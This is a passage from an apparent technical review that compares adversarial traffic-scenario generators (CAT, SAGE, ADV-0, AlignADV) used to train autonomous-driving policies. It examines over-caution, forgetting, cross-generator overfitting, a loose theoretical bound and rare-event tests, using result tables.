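| ADV-0's rerun, TD3 only | 73% / 21% | 71% / 21% | 76% / 16% |
| ADV-0's rerun, mean of six algorithms | 69% / 21% | 68% / 20% | 72% / 18% |

Training against rule-based attacks lowered route completion by about 10 points in the first two experiments and barely lowered it in ADV-0's. Training against CAT did not lower it in the original comparison, lowered it by five points in SAGE's rerun, and raised it by about three in ADV-0's. The five-point loss is not much larger than the variation between runs, which was four points for log replay and two for CAT.

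Speed is clearer evidence of caution than route completion, which understates caution when the simulator allows slower policies extra time. In ordinary traffic, Nie and colleagues measured average speeds of 9.0 metres per second for the policy trained in log replay, 7.2 for the CAT policy and 6.0 for the rule-based policy. The rule-based policy was a third slower than the log-replay policy but covered only an eighth less of the route, so its drives must have lasted roughly a third longer.

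Driving slowly did not make the rule-based policy safer overall. In ordinary traffic, it crashed or left the road 52 times per 100 episodes, compared with 50 for the log-replay policy. If each episode ends at the first crash or departure from the road, the rule-based policy left the road in about 39 of every 100 episodes and the log-replay policy in about 27.

It is unclear why ADV-0's rerun found so little caution. The reward in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* includes a speed bonus of $0.1v$ per step, but this bonus adds no reward for covering a given distance sooner. A car moving at $v$ metres per second covers $0.1v$ metres in a tenth of a second, so the bonus also adds up to the distance driven and simply doubles the reward per metre.

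The curriculum shared by the adversarial methods in the ADV-0 experiments is a more plausible explanation, because it seems to have left some episodes free of attacks. ADV-0 also tested the version of each policy that did best in validation, so a policy that became timid late in training could have gone unnoticed.

Over-caution also depends on the learning algorithm. With PPO, training on rule-based attacks cut route completion in ordinary traffic from 70% to 61%, but with each of the other five algorithms it changed by less than two points. With all six, policies trained against CAT completed at least as much of the route as those trained in log replay. So neither CAT's attacks nor the cruder rule-based ones always make a policy over-cautious.

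### Filtering out unsolvable attacks

Mei and colleagues blame much of the over-caution on attacks that no driver could survive, such as a sudden rear-end collision from a blind spot. They cite Feng and colleagues, also from 2026, for the claim that training on such attacks makes policies too conservative or even causes training to collapse.

The caution probably comes from decisions made earlier in the scene, because an attack in which every action fails can't by itself favour caution over boldness. A car that never enters the junction can't be trapped there, so a policy that often gets trapped learns to stay out. Mei and colleagues count a scenario as solvable only if some policy can reach a minimum return. If that minimum is higher than the return for standing still, stopping at the start doesn't count as a solution.

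Attacks can't be tested against every possible policy, so AlignADV uses a rule-based expert as a stand-in. The expert drives against candidate attacks, and its results supply the pairs for preference training, a method ADV-0 also uses. In AlignADV, the preferred paths are dangerous but leave the expert a way out. The training changes the generator's parameters but not its design, so the method could be applied to other generators.

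If the expert survives an attack, the attack is solvable, but if it crashes, a better driver might still have escaped. The expert's habits also affect which attacks pass the filter. An expert that mainly brakes, like the one in the SAGE experiments, would approve attacks that braking solves and reject those that need a swerve. Filtering with it would remove unsolvable scenes, but the policy would still learn to slow down.

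When scenes were picked at random, training on the filtered attacks took about 27% fewer steps than CAT to reach the crash target in ordinary traffic, but only about 6% fewer under attack. The faster learning in ordinary traffic is consistent with unsolvable attacks mostly damaging normal driving. But reaching a crash target doesn't show whether the policy also became less timid, and a timid policy might reach it sooner.

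### Forgetting ordinary driving

A policy uses the same parameters in every kind of traffic, so a change that helps it escape an attack can spoil how it follows a lane or crosses a junction. If training contains only attacks, nothing corrects the damage. Ordinary scenes in the mix provide the correction, but its strength depends on their share. When a fraction $p$ of episodes contains attacks, training maximises

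$$p\,J_{\text{attack}}+(1-p)\,J_{\text{ordinary}}$$

When half the episodes contain attacks, a one-point gain under attack offsets a loss of up to one point in ordinary traffic. At 90%, where SAGE's schedule ends, it offsets a loss of up to nine points. By the earlier estimate, about 98% of AlignADV's episodes contain attacks from the halfway point on, so the same gain would offset a loss of up to 49 points.

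These exchange rates matter only where the two kinds of driving conflict, and the results suggest the two mostly don't. In the table of three experiments, no policy trained on attacks crashed more often in ordinary traffic than the matching policy trained in log replay. Nie and colleagues present SAGE's good results in ordinary traffic as evidence that its schedule reduces forgetting. However, a good final score doesn't show whether the policy lost ability during training. That requires testing the same policy before and after it trains on the attacks.

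ADV-0 makes such a comparison with two planners first trained to imitate human drivers. PlanTF scores several possible paths and picks one, while SMART builds a path piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence. The table gives their crash rates and route completion before and after fine-tuning with ADV-0.

| Planner | Ordinary traffic, crashes | Ordinary traffic, completion | ADV-0's attacks, crashes | ADV-0's attacks, completion |
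|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF, before | 22.0% | 72.7% | 42.0% | 58.1% |
| PlanTF, after | 19.9% | 73.8% | 29.3% | 65.5% |
| SMART, before | 25.5% | 68.6% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| SMART, after | 23.0% | 70.5% | 34.0% | 61.0% |

Both planners improved greatly under attack. They also improved slightly in ordinary traffic, though by no more than the variation between runs, so there is no sign of forgetting. The comparison didn't vary the share of ordinary scenes in training, so it can't show how much those scenes helped prevent forgetting.

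The fine-tuned planners also strayed further from a target speed of 10 metres per second, which the researchers interpret as safer, more conservative driving. But planned progress over the next two seconds rose by 16% for PlanTF and 14% for SMART, which is hard to reconcile with slower driving.

Forgetting is a greater risk in a method that fine-tunes a policy mainly on attacks. In each round of training in *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a diffusion model generates attacks on the current policy, a simulator runs them, and the policy trains on the results. The attacks can involve several cars; for example, a distant car may press a nearer one, which then endangers the ego vehicle.

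In the published pseudocode, each round starts with an empty store and adds only new attacks. Unless the update step brings in other data, that round's training includes no ordinary scenes or attacks from earlier rounds. Guo and colleagues report substantial gains in robustness after fine-tuning, and that their generator beats the strongest earlier method at finding collisions by 9% on the nuScenes driving dataset and by up to 21% on nuPlan. Those percentages don't measure how well the tuned policy drives. Gains in robustness are most informative on scenes held out from the tuning, since a policy can improve on familiar scenes by memorising them. It also matters whether the policy avoids crashes by accelerating and braking more harshly.

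### Testing policies on each other's attacks

Overfitting shows up when a policy handles the attacks it trained on better than attacks from another generator. Nie and colleagues tested for this by running four policies against three generators. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision.

| Trained against | SAGE's attacks | CAT's attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 31% | 31% | 33% |
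| CAT | 37% | 30% | 39% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 35% | 29% |
| No attacks | 44% | 45% | 46% |

Each generator's attacks caused the fewest collisions for the policy trained on them. On average, the three attack-trained policies collided in 30.0% of episodes against their own training attacks and in 34.6% against attacks from the other two generators. Both averages weight the three policies and the three generators equally, so the 4.6-point gap doesn't come from one policy being better or one generator being harder.

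When they faced an unfamiliar generator, the policies trained with attacks still kept about 70% of their improvement over the policy trained without them, which collided in 45.2% of episodes on average. SAGE's policy did about one point worse against other attacks than against its own, while CAT's did eight points worse. Nie and colleagues attribute this difference to the range of attack strengths in SAGE's training, which is plausible, but the two generators also differ in other ways.

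Collision rates alone make some of these policies look better than they are. The policy trained on rule-based attacks completed only 50% to 57% of the route across the three tests. Against SAGE's attacks, the CAT policy completed 58% of the route, while the policy trained without any attacks completed 62%.

The corresponding test in the ADV-0 paper gives a different picture. These crash rates are averages over the six learning algorithms.

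| Trained against | ADV-0's attacks | CAT's attacks | Rule-based attacks | SAGE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 29% | 27% | 22% | 26% |
| CAT | 33% | 31% | 26% | 31% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33% | 31% | 28% | 31% |
| No attacks | 37% | 37% | 31% | 34% |

ADV-0 says that competing methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones, but these averages don't show that pattern. Policies trained on rule-based attacks crashed more often against those attacks than CAT policies did. Across the three generators used for both training and testing, the average crash rate was 29.4% against a policy's own training attacks and 28.7% against the others. Policies trained with TD3 show no advantage on familiar attacks either when considered separately, so the choice of learning algorithm doesn't explain why the two papers disagree.

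Updating the generator during training is meant to prevent overfitting. It lowered ADV-0's crash rate from 25.8% to 24.0%, averaged over all the test traffic, including ordinary recordings. This 1.8-point drop is smaller than the typical variation between runs, which is two to three points.

Both cross-evaluations cover a narrow range of opponents. SAGE, CAT and ADV-0 all start from the same motion predictor, DenseTNT, so a policy overfitted to patterns in DenseTNT's predictions could pass all three tests. The rule-based generator is less similar, but it also fixes the hostile car's path in advance.

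### A guarantee that is too loose to help

The ADV-0 paper also offers a mathematical argument that robustness to its attacks carries over to real traffic. If real traffic stays close enough to what the original predictor expects, the policy's expected return there satisfies

$$J_{\text{real}}\ \ge\ J_{\text{attack}}-\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

Here $V_{\max}$ is the largest value the policy can expect from any state, and $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the updated generator differs from the original predictor. The guarantee weakens as $D$ grows.

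At the settings used in the experiments, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the paper reports a drift of 0.27 after two million steps. If that figure is the $D$ in the formula and $V_{\max}$ is 60 points, the subtracted term is about 4,400 points. The policy's average return is about 46, so the formula guarantees only that its real return will be no worse than roughly −4,300. $D$ would have to be about 0.0000014 to bring the subtracted term down to 10 points. Evidence that the policy transfers to real traffic therefore has to come from tests.

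### Rare events from real recordings

ADV-0 tested its policies on rare events from 500 Waymo scenes that were not used in training. The events were of four kinds: cars less than 0.4 seconds from colliding, road users crossing the same spot within a second of each other, very hard braking or jerky driving, and unusual patterns of movement. The other cars replayed their recorded movements in one version of the test and followed IDM and a lane-changing rule in the other.

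The table gives two of the measures. A near miss is an episode in which the ego vehicle doesn't collide but comes within a second of a collision or within half a metre of another road user. The last two columns give the share of time when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 6 m/s².

| Trained against | Near misses, log replay | Near misses, IDM traffic | Hard braking needed, log replay | Hard braking needed, IDM traffic |
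|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 61% | 63% | 36% | 34% |
| CAT | 75% | 83% | 51% | 45% |
| Rule-based attacks | 69% | 74% | 52% | 49% |
| No attacks | 85% | 90% | 69% | 70% |

Every kind of attack training reduced both measures, and ADV-0 reduced them most. This is useful evidence because none of the generators produced the events. ADV-0's policies also drove more smoothly, with about 40% less jerk than policies trained without attacks.

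But a policy could lower its near-miss rate by crashing more often, since a near miss that becomes a crash no longer counts, and the paper reports no crash rate for this test. It doesn't report speed or route completion here either, so extra caution could explain some of the improvement. The samples are also small, with 16 to 37 scenes in each of the four groups if the listed shares refer to the 500 scenes.

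Every policy had more near misses among reactive IDM cars than in log replay, even though reactive cars can respond to other traffic. In scenes with crossing paths, the smallest time to collision for ADV-0's policies averaged 2.6 seconds in log replay and 0.5 seconds in IDM traffic. This may be because IDM cars largely ignore traffic from the side, so a car that no longer follows its recorded timing can drive into a conflict that the human driver avoided.

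The IDM cars react, but they don't try to cause collisions. The test therefore measures how a policy handles dangerous moments among ordinary drivers, not how it handles an adversary that reacts to its driving in order to hit it.

### Why fixed paths can't test for reactive attacks

The ego vehicle can respond to a fixed-path adversary without the adversary adjusting in return. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 metres per second towards a point 45 metres away, which the adversary will cross in three seconds. If the ego vehicle slows to 12 metres per second, it is still nine metres short when the adversary crosses, and it passes safely behind. A reactive adversary could respond to the slowdown by crossing 0.75 seconds later and hit the ego vehicle.

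More fixed-path tests don't solve the problem. The generator can aim a new path at the policy's slower drive, but the policy can then slow further or speed up, and the new path won't change. The tests don't show how a hostile car would react to those responses, so two policies with identical scores could perform very differently against an adversary that waits to see what the policy does before acting.

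A policy that learns to handle fixed paths may still handle reactive attacks, but only a test with a reactive adversary can show whether it does. In Stoler and colleagues' test with SEAL, policies trained on CAT's fixed paths crashed less often than policies trained without adversaries but left the road more often.
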